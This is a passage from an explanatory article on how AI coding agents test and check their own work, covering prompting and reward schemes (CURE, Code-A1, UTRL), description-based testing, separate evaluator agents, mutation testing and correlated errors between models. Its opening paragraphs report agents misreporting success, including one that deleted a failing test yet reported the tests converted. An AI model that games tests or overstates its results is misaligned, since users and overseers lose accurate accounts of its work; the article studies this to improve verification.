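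Severe cases are much less common in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 per cent. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but marked the tests as successfully converted in its report. Zhang's rate is not comparable with Tosato's, because Zhang counted only severe cases, while Tosato counted any misleading report on tasks that involved a lot of reading.

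False reports also take up users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which agents later admitted that a report had been wrong. The most common problem was overstated success. On average, dealing with a false report took 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes.

Newer models may be less likely to falsely claim that they have completed a task. Anthropic reports this improvement over previous models in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests. The comparison doesn't show how often false claims still occur.

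It is often unclear whether models intend these reports to mislead. In the August 2026 experiments, misleading reports appeared across 20 models, and the reasoning before them often contained no plan to deceive. The model might write only that it would now summarise its work. One possible explanation is that training has rewarded reports that sound successful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that an evaluator that gives credit for stated success may reward the report instead of the work. A model could then earn its reward without writing or running even an easy test.

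## Can prompting or training make models look for disproof?

Prompting and training can both make models test cases that don't fit their current guess more often, and models that do so usually find more hidden rules. The gains are clearest for models that reason before answering. Unit tests are harder to improve this way because the model must also know the correct result, which the main training methods get from outside the model.

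### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues, who found with a number game that models mostly chose positive tests, also tried two instructions, Dual-Goal and Think-in-Opposites, that psychologists had developed for people playing Wason's 2-4-6 task. Gale and Ball (2006) studied why Dual-Goal helps people find the rule. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) found that training people in Think-in-Opposites made it easier for them to disprove their guesses.

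In the Dual-Goal version, triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others are called MED, and the player must find the rule for each. This is logically the same task, since MED just means "not DAX". But a triple that doesn't fit the player's guess for DAX is also a positive test of their guess for MED, so the player can keep the habit of positive testing and still try cases outside the original guess. For example, someone who thinks DAX means "going up by two" might try 2, 4, 7 as an example of MED and learn that it is DAX.

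In Think-in-Opposites, the player is told to pick one feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. For instance, the gaps in 2, 4, 6 are equal, so the player might try a triple with unequal gaps. If that triple also fits the hidden rule, equal gaps probably don't matter.

The table shows averages for the six thinking configurations and the five others. The ratio is again that of negative to positive tests.

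| | Ordinary prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved, with thinking | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Ratio, with thinking | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Games solved, without thinking | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Ratio, without thinking | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The paper's summary reports that average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent, but those figures match the thinking configurations alone. Across all eleven configurations, average success rose from about 32 to 39 per cent.

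With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B solved 26 of 80 games with the ordinary prompt but only eight with Dual-Goal. Much of the drop came before any testing, because the number of games it solved with its first guess fell from 18 to eight. Having to state two rules at once, with no room to reason, may have made its guesses worse.

The ratios are higher partly because the Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to try triples that contradict its current idea. The rise in negative tests therefore shows that the model can follow this instruction, but not that it has become more sceptical of its guesses.

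### Better tests or better ideas?

The instructions may also have helped models think of rules they would otherwise have missed. The next table gives the average success of the thinking configurations on each kind of hidden rule.

| Kind of rule | Ordinary prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, such as "descending" | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| Odd and even numbers | 26% | 38% | 50% |
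| Signs, such as "all negative" | 14% | 72% | 26% |
| Number properties, such as "all prime" | 65% | 57% | 71% |

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the benefits are not concentrated in one kind of rule. That seems right for Think-in-Opposites, but Dual-Goal helped far more with rules about signs than with any other kind, and models did slightly worse with it on rules about number properties. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on sign rules rose from 40 to 93 per cent, but its ratio on those games rose only from 0.51 to 0.52, so more negative tests can't explain the improvement. Perhaps having to describe the triples that don't fit made the model notice signs.

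The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules and allowed four tests per game. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rates barely changed. Qwen3-14B stayed at 79 per cent, and Qwen3-32B rose from 77 to 79 per cent. The smallest model improved from 69 to 78 per cent. Extra negative tests seem to add little when the right rule is already on the model's list, though four tests also leave little room for a better strategy to help.

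Longer reasoning could explain some of the gains. Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn with Dual-Goal as with the ordinary prompt. But QwQ-32B solved 59 per cent of games with Think-in-Opposites, up from 50, while writing fewer tokens.

In the Blicket test, where the model must work out which objects switch on a machine, the researchers tried only Think-in-Opposites, because Dual-Goal needs a clear opposite, which a guess about objects lacks. Qwen3-32B with thinking improved from 57 to 86 per cent. The other four thinking configurations gained between 2 and 11 percentage points, and configurations without thinking did not improve on average.

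### Training the habit into a model

A prompt helps only if someone includes it, and each new task may need its own version. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to train models to test this way without the prompt.

First, a "teacher" model played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, using different sets of rules from those in the final evaluation. With 45 tests per game, this produced 72,000 training examples. Each example contained the game so far and the teacher's response when choosing the next test, including its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the Think-in-Opposites prompt with the ordinary one and trained a "student" model to produce the teacher's response. The student thus learned to respond to ordinary instructions as if it had been told to think in opposites. The examples covered the choice of tests but not the guesses, and they included games the teacher had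 failed to solve.

| Student | Source of the training examples | Games solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

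Qwen3-32B's gain from its own examples is strong evidence that training can replace the prompt in this game. The smaller model's gain from its own examples just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Qwen3-8B also doubled its success by learning from the larger model's ordinary games, although its ratio did not change significantly. A student can evidently learn better reasoning from a stronger teacher without learning to run many more negative tests. Adding Think-in-Opposites to the teacher's prompt raised the student's success by another 15 percentage points.

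Some of the benefit of training carried over to the Blicket test. Qwen3-32B improved from 57 to 77 per cent without a special prompt, which was still below the 86 per cent it reached with the prompt and no training. Its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B went only from 32 to 34 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested the trained models on competition mathematics. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they told it so and asked it to review its work, allowing up to five more attempts. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end.

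| Model | Problem set | Before training | After training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | Beyond AIME | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | Beyond AIME | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Jhaveri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the habit of questioning a guess carried over to a new subject. The pattern is a little odd, since the smaller model improved at mathematics but not at the Blicket test, while the larger one did the reverse. The larger model may simply have had less room to improve at mathematics. The two significant results are also fairly weak evidence, since both p-values are close to 0.05 and there were four comparisons.

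The cause of the gain is also unclear. The final scores include problems solved on the first attempt, before the model had any mistake to reconsider. The mathematics experiment didn't include a model trained on its own tests from ordinary games, so it can't show whether thinking in opposites mattered or whether any practice at the number game would have been enough. Because the researchers told the model when it was wrong, the experiment also can't show whether training helps a model suspect an error by itself.

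### A reward for tests that separate right from wrong

In Zhao and colleagues' study, telling models to look for mistakes in the code hardly improved their unit tests. Several groups have instead trained models on tests that expose faults.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes an early method in which a model added bugs to working programs and then looked for inputs on which the buggy versions failed. The working programs supplied the expected outputs, and the model learned by imitating the resulting tests.

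CURE, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead. Its reward comes from a common way of using tests, in which a model writes several programs and several tests for a task and keeps the program that passes the most tests. This works if correct programs tend to pass more of the tests than wrong ones do. Three probabilities determine whether they will:

- p_u is the chance that a test the model writes is correct, meaning that it expects the right result.
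- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so its chance of passing a randomly chosen test is p_u. A wrong program's chance is p_u × p_01 + (1 − p_u) × p_00. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct program's average lead per test:

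μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

The first part of the formula counts correct tests that catch the wrong program, and the second counts incorrect tests that the wrong program passes. Suppose 80 per cent of tests are correct, and the wrong program passes half the correct tests and a fifth of the incorrect ones. Then μ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, and after ten tests the correct program leads by 3.6 passes on average.

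Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, adding tests brings the chance of ranking the correct program above the wrong one as close to 1 as desired, but if μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. If only 30 per cent of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 80 per cent of the correct tests and half of the incorrect ones, μ is −0.29.

The formula gives a natural score to each kind of test of the leap-year function.

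| What the test expects | Correct function | Faulty function | Correct function's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 is not a leap year (fault-revealing) | Passes | Fails | +1 |
| 2024 is a leap year (uninformative) | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| 2000 is not a leap year (invalid) | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| 1900 is a leap year (fault-enforcing) | Fails | Passes | −1 |

CURE applies the same idea to a batch of programs during training. If every correct program passes a test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. A fault-enforcing test therefore lowers the model's reward.

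Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on five sets of programming problems. On average, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of correct programs rose by 5.3 points, or by 9.0 when the model wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose among them.

The CURE researchers also tried the simpler reward they had warned against, given for any test that every correct program passes. After 100 training steps with that reward, wrong programs passed 42.2 per cent of correct tests and 14.7 per cent of incorrect ones. With CURE's reward the figures were lower, but wrong programs still passed 36.5 per cent of correct tests and 9.1 per cent of incorrect ones.

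The proof also assumes that the tests are independent. If a model misunderstands a task, μ may be negative on that task even if it is well above zero on average.

### Two models with opposing rewards

*Code-A1*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues, trains one model to write programs and another to break them. Using separate models guards against self-collusion, so the tester can safely see the code.

At first, the coder's reward is simply the share of the tester's tests that its program passes. The tester's reward has two parts:

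reward = α × (share of tests that are valid) + (1 − α) × (1 − share of tests the program passes)

A valid test runs without error, doesn't repeat another test and has the right expected result. If a test's only fault is a wrong expected result, the system corrects that result before running the test on the program. The number α sets the balance between validity and difficulty, and the main experiments used 0.5.

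| Tests | Valid | Program passes | Tester's reward | Coder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and correct | 100% | 100% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Harder, with some mistakes | 80% | 40% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Revealing inputs, all with wrong expected results | 0% | 0% after correction | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |

The tester earns more reward by moving from the easy tests to the harder ones, even though it makes more mistakes. In the last row, it earns some reward for finding a revealing input such as 1900 even if it gets the answer wrong, and the full reward only if the answer is also right.

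When a program fails tests, the system stores them in a "Mistake Book". Half of the coder's reward then depends on how it does on these stored tests, which discourages it from reintroducing bugs it had fixed. The tester gets a higher reward if its new tests are harder than the stored ones.

Changing α shows why the tester needs both parts of the reward. When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded the smallest model only for difficulty, training became unstable and the tests were poor. Rewarding it only for validity led it to settle on trivial tests. This second result is direct evidence that a badly chosen reward can teach a model to write easy tests, even when the model gains nothing from the code passing them.

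One task in the study was to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to zero, without listing the same set twice. The coder's early program passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers. As training went on, the tester began to write lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

The overall gains were smaller than this example might suggest. The smallest coder's average score on three programming benchmarks rose from 51.2 to 57.0 per cent. It reached 56.2 per cent with training on human-written tests, and 55.9 per cent when a single model played both roles without seeing the code. The largest coder scored between 70.4 and 70.7 per cent with all three methods.

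The new testers wrote correct tests more often than the single models did. But when each model wrote five tests, the new testers detected slightly fewer planted faults, measured by mutation score, at all three model sizes. For the largest models, the scores were 53.1 per cent for the new testers and 55.6 per cent for the single models. Training with opposing rewards seems to have improved the tests' expected results more than their ability to catch faults.

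Seeing the code helped the smallest tester. When the researchers hid it during training, the accuracy of the model's tests and its mutation score each fell by about 3 percentage points. Konstantinou and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary models, which wrote tests that caught fewer faults when the models could see the faulty code. A model can apparently learn to look for weaknesses in code instead of copying the code's answers, though the training comparison covered only one small model.

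Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar method called UTRL. Its tester receives only the task description. The main part of the tester's reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test, so catching four of six programs scores 0.67. A second part rewards valid tests but gives little credit to a tester that writes only one or two, because otherwise a single trivial test would get the full validity score.

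Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the tests by using them to choose among 32 programs that Qwen3-8B had written for each competition problem.

| Tests used to choose the program | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|
| None (average program) | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate good tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 14.9% |
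| The benchmark's own tests | About 21% |

A small model trained with UTRL therefore did better than a much larger one from the same year, and achieved about half the improvement possible with the benchmark's own tests. When Lee and colleagues used UTRL to train the 7-billion-parameter model that CURE had used, its tests led to a correct choice 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for CURE's.

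The contest between the two models did not keep producing gains. At the end of the first round, the tester caught about 63 per cent of the coder's programs. That figure dropped to 38 per cent after the coder trained against those tests, then rose to 45 per cent after the tester trained further. A third round brought no notable improvement.

### Where the right answers come from

None of these methods teaches a model to find errors using only its own judgement. The CURE paper emphasises that the method needs no correct programs, but it does need trusted tests to decide which of the model's programs count as correct. *Code-A1* and UTRL use a reference solution to check each expected result, as does *ATGen* (2025), which trains a tester on increasingly difficult faulty programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that UTRL depends on a reference.

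The rewards work because of the outside standard. Opposing rewards alone would not reveal a mistake that the coder and the tester shared, such as the belief that 1900 was a leap year. But if the tester happened to try 1900, a correct reference solution would replace the tester's wrong expected answer, and the program would fail the test.

If the standard used in training has gaps, the model would learn them too. Suppose none of CURE's trusted tests checked the year 1900. The faulty leap-year function would then count as correct. Because that function fails the test "1900 is not a leap year", the test could not earn a positive reward, and training would discourage the model from writing a test that could expose the bug.

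However, the model needs the outside standard only during training. Afterwards it can write tests for new tasks from a description alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a model trained with CURE to write tests for training another model, and report gains comparable to those from trusted tests. This saves human effort on the new tasks, though the test-writing model still had to learn from trusted tests.

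### Finding a counterexample on request

A model may miss a mistake because it doesn't look for one, or because it looks and can't find it. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by telling models that a program was wrong and asking for an input on which it would fail. A model that accepts that the program is wrong has no reason to avoid inputs that would expose the mistake.

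The REFUTE benchmark contains 324 incorrect solutions that people submitted to programming contests. The model writes a short program that prints an input, and the benchmark compares the incorrect solution's output with that of a hidden correct one. The model doesn't have to state the right output, so the task mainly measures whether it can find an input that makes the incorrect solution fail.

In February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini found a counterexample for about 9 per cent of the solutions, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve nearly half of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, which could solve an estimated 44 per cent of the problems, refuted 5.8 per cent of the solutions, or 8.6 per cent when it could run code. When the researchers showed the models a correct solution, o3-mini's score rose only to 9.3 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 4.6 per cent.

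Sinha and colleagues chose these errors to be hard. They gave priority to solutions that had passed many tests before failing, and half of the final set had passed at least 17 tests. They also removed 58 solutions that failed on random inputs that a model generated without seeing the code. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how models would do on ordinary bugs.

People often search for counterexamples by trying many inputs, but the models rarely did. When the researchers told them to generate random inputs and compare the suspect program with a slow but simple solution of their own, o3-mini's score stayed at about 8 per cent. But this approach refuted a further 6 per cent of the solutions that its other attempts had missed.

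Many of these searches ended with an input that the suspect program handled correctly, usually because the model's own simple solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could use the benchmark's correct solution for the comparison, its score rose from 4.0 to 15.1 per cent. Even a model that was trying to disprove a program did worse without a reliable source for the right answer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because models have become far better at programming. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests to break contest solutions, and acknowledges that the agent may still miss subtle errors in an algorithm. In Goel and colleagues' study, tests written by agents caught most planted faults, but those faults were probably easier to expose than the errors in REFUTE.

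## Which ways of arranging the work make checks more independent?

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests is the best-supported way to make checks more independent without retraining. Other arrangements change who judges the work, how the tester finds inputs that expose bugs, or which tests the model writing the code can see.

| Arrangement | What the checker works from | What stays hidden | Main extra cost |
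|---|---|---|---|
| Test from a description | A statement of the code's purpose | The code, from the tester | One more model call |
| Use a separate judge | The running program and agreed criteria | The maker's conversation, from the judge | A second agent and repeated rounds of work |
| Plant faults | The code and faulty copies of it | Nothing | Running the tests on every copy |
| Make the test fail first | A known or suspected fault | The repair, which doesn't exist yet | One more test run |
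| State general properties | A rule that should hold for every input | The code, if the author chooses | Many runs of the program |
| Hold tests back | Tests that played no part in the work | The tests, from the maker | Tests that can't guide the work |

### Testing from a description

In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, models caught more faults when they worked from the task description without seeing the code. Many real programs have no such description, so Zhao and colleagues had a model write one by reading a method and summarising its purpose without quoting the code. In a second call, the model wrote the tests from this summary and some of the surrounding code, without seeing the method itself.

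This can work because code contains clues to its purpose. A model that reads a function named "is_leap_year" may well describe the full Gregorian rule, even if the function checks only for divisibility by 4.

The researchers used the same 318 faulty Java methods as in their main experiment. The table shows averages across the 13 model configurations.

| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Fault-revealing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Methods whose fault a test exposed |
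|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method | 104 | 138 | 45 |
| The faulty method and the description | 122 | 146 | 52 |
| The description | 187 | 113 | 73 |
| An improved description | 230 | 87 | 87 |

When the model was given the code along with the description, most of the gain in fault-revealing tests disappeared, and it wrote slightly more fault-enforcing tests than it did from the code alone. To write the improved description, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing checks, then described how a correct version would behave. A similar instruction had hardly helped when the model could still see the code while writing tests. Looking for mistakes seems to help only if the model writes down what the code should do and then works from that description.

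A bug can carry over into the description because the model writing it still reads the faulty code. One method in the study inserts a piece of text into a web page. It should first "escape" the text, which means replacing characters that a browser would otherwise treat as code, but the faulty version skips this step. In the basic description, the model wrote that the text should be properly escaped, as if whoever supplied the text should do that. Three of the tests based on this description enforced the fault, and none revealed it. In the improved description, the method itself escapes the text, and five of the resulting tests revealed the fault.

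Two people read all 636 improved descriptions from two of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the bug in 15 per cent of its descriptions and gave the correct behaviour in 62 per cent. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21 and 47 per cent. Of the methods whose Gemini description repeated the bug, half received at least one fault-enforcing test, compared with 7 per cent of the other methods. Even a correct description led to a fault-revealing test for only 40 per cent of methods, so the tester still often missed the revealing input or got the expected output wrong.

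A programmer usually doesn't know whether the code has a bug, so the method also has to work on correct code. On correct code, the share of tests that failed rose on average from 37.5 to 39.0 per cent when the models were given the description instead of the code. Both figures are high, and seem to include the tests that did not compile, which were about a fifth of the total. The failure rate rose by 8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell by 7 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Line coverage increased slightly, from 71 to 75 per cent.

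All the bugs came from public Java projects, whose purpose a model can often guess. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one may guess wrongly in specialised or private systems, where the code follows rules the model has never seen.

### A separate judge

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building web pages and whole applications with teams of agents. When the agents evaluated their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst for design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer.

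The engineer divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the application in stages. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded each stage. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of problems. The planner left out technical details because a mistake in them could have spread to everything built on them.

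Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. One stage had 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone. Agreeing on the criteria before any code exists prevents the generator from fitting them to what it has built. But the generator drafts the criteria, so both agents can still accept the same misreading of the request.

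Separating the roles did not by itself remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then concluded that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator's standards therefore came partly from a person, so a team that only adds a second agent shouldn't expect the same result.

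The engineer asked both this arrangement and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. In the arrangement's program, the engineer could play the game, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way. The arrangement cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

This is one team's experience with a few applications. The comparison also can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features and the three agents did much more work. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build more without help, so the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the application only at the end. The evaluator was then an unnecessary expense for tasks that the generator already handled well. It still found gaps in harder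 work, such as a recording button in a music program that switched on and off without recording anything.

### Planting faults for the tests to catch

The small faults that mutation testing plants in a program can also guide the writing of new tests, because each fault that existing tests miss points to behaviour they don't check. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a particular kind of fault, in this case violations of users' privacy.

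The system gives a model a past privacy bug and prompts it to introduce a similar one into another piece of code. If the existing tests still pass, a model checks whether the new bug changes the program's behaviour. The system then gives a model both versions of the code and prompts it to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the version with the bug.

From 10,795 pieces of code, the system produced 571 new tests and 4,660 planted faults that it classified as real changes. Of the tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that aimed only at line coverage would have discarded them. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests but considered only 36 per cent relevant to privacy.

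The instructions to the model describe the current code as correct, and every new test must pass on it. Suppose a leap-year function follows the full Gregorian rule, but its tests cover only 2020, 2023 and 2024. If the system deletes the century clause, all three tests still pass, which signals that a test for 1900 is missing. If the programmer never wrote that clause, the system has nothing to delete, and it rejects a test that correctly expects "no" for 1900 because the test fails on the current code. Planting faults helps a test writer find better inputs, but the expected results still come from the code.

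In *GEM*, Celik and Mahmoud applied the idea to several programming languages. A model wrote tests and repaired those that failed to run. It then received up to ten planted faults that its tests had missed and had one chance to strengthen the tests. On Python programs, the mutation score rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and sample. It rose by around one point in Java and not at all in C++, where scores were already high. These figures cover only programs for which the model produced tests that ran. On the Python samples, the two best models did so for around 70 to 80 per cent of programs and the other two for 20 to 35 per cent, partly because some programs had missing parts.

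GEM used the same mutation process to guide the tests and to grade them, so the tests had an advantage when they were graded. Celik and Mahmoud acknowledge this and call for trials on real faults, or on planted ones that the model hasn't seen.

The same caution applies to *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), which reports mutation scores of about 89 per cent on two sets of Java problems. In GEM's evaluation, models scored about 90 per cent on a Java set with the same name as one of these before they received any feedback. The method may have little room to improve scores on such simple problems.

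### Making a test fail first

A programmer who learns that a leap-year function wrongly accepts 1900 can write a test for that year and watch it fail before fixing the function. This takes only one extra run, but Goel and colleagues found that agents rarely do it. It helps only with faults that someone already suspects.

Meta has tried a related rule for faults that nobody has noticed yet. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding tests that pass on the existing program and fail on a proposed change to it. In one version, a model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists mistakes the programmer could have made. It adds each mistake to the old program and writes tests to catch it. The system then runs those tests on the real change.

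This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9 per cent of the changes. A simpler version, which treated the change as a planted fault and ignored its purpose, did so for 4.0 per cent. Thinking about what could go wrong apparently helped the model find more useful inputs.

A failing test of this kind shows only that the program's behaviour has changed, which may be what the programmer wanted. For example, if someone corrects the leap-year function, the test "1900 is a leap year" passes on the old version and fails on the new one, so the test seems to have found a bug. Automatic filters cut the number of cases people had to review by about 70 per cent. The researchers then asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

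### Stating general properties

In property-based testing, the author states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries many inputs to find one that breaks it. For leap years, one such rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function counts 100, so it fails whichever year the 400 begin with. The author doesn't have to think of 1900, or know whether it was a leap year, for the test to catch the error.

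However, a poorly chosen property can miss the fault or even cause the test to reject correct code. The faulty function satisfies the true property that every leap year is divisible by 4. An author who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might also write that any four consecutive years contain exactly one leap year. The faulty function always passes this test, but the correct function fails it for 1897 to 1900 because 1900 was not a leap year.

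If a model takes the rule it tests from the code, the test can repeat the code's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues, *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, which found that when a model alternates between writing code and tests, tests derived from faulty code can reinforce its flaws. A rule taken from a specification avoids this, and testing it on thousands of inputs makes up for poorly chosen examples.

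### Holding tests back

The maker can't fit its work to tests it never sees. The hidden tests in SpecBench exposed programs that passed nearly every visible test but failed when features had to work together. Hidden tests can still miss a great deal, as the agents' missile-launch programs show.

In that experiment, Ron and colleagues gave each agent a specification and 15 examples, then ran its program on 200 cases the agent had not seen. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program and five crashed immediately. Four more gave wrong answers on the unseen cases, and the remaining 48 passed. On a million further inputs, 21 of those 48 gave some wrong answers.

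The numbers explain why. Eighteen of the 21 failed on between 100 and 1,000 of the million inputs. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests. A 95 per cent chance of catching the fault would require about 7,500. Tests aimed at the hardest parts of the specification could catch it with far fewer, but somebody has to know which parts are hard.

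Hidden tests also become less useful if the maker can keep trying until it passes. Suppose each wrong program has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. If the maker submits ten wrong programs, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The final check therefore needs tests whose results the maker has never received.

### Is a second model independent?

Using a different model for the check seems an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. The earliest large test of this idea used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers from two universities each write a version of a missile-launch program and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each version passed 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

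On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, and in two cases eight failed at once. If the versions had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 joint failures. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. They made this mistake because they lacked the same piece of knowledge about numerical calculation, not because of the specification.

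Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one fairly small program, and that separate versions could still be useful even if less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the repetition with coding agents supported the original finding.

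Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' joint failures to the step that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' models. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, so a second program in another language would often have confirmed the first one's mistake.

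Choosing a different model helps more than changing the language or the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by 12 models for 224 contest problems. They removed programs that failed basic tests and took majority votes among groups of the rest. The average program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time, and voting among five raised this to 91 per cent. Voting achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Telling models to write unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

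Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Part of the overlap arises because some tests are hard for every program, whichever model wrote it. The overlap is still a problem for someone relying on a second model, because a check would be most useful on those hard cases.

Models that judge finished work share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

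n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges, this gives about 3.5, which matches the researchers' estimate. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, a significant difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the shared errors.

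If a judge shares the wrong belief that led a model to its answer, the judge will mark that answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same provider. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about grading, because human raters sometimes disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions.

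Two checks can also depend on the same material. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly separate checks imported the same constants. If a status code was wrong there, both checks used the wrong code, so comparing their results could not reveal the error. Someone found the errors only when they went through the data again because the results seemed thin.

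### What people still have to review

Someone who knows what the program is for has to check which failing tests expose real faults. In the Java study, only about one in five of the tests that ran and failed exposed the fault, even when the model worked from a description, and the rest were invalid. At Meta, engineers confirmed a similar share, eight of 41.

Passing tests also need review if their expected results came from the code. Charoosaei and colleagues found that such tests often enforce faults, and simulated what happens when nobody checks them. They added the faults from successive pull requests to a single copy of each project, along with the tests that enforced them. At the end of each project's history, 83 to 92 per cent of the faults still had a test enforcing them, and the developers' own tests detected only 14 to 30 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at failing tests would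 have missed most of these faults.

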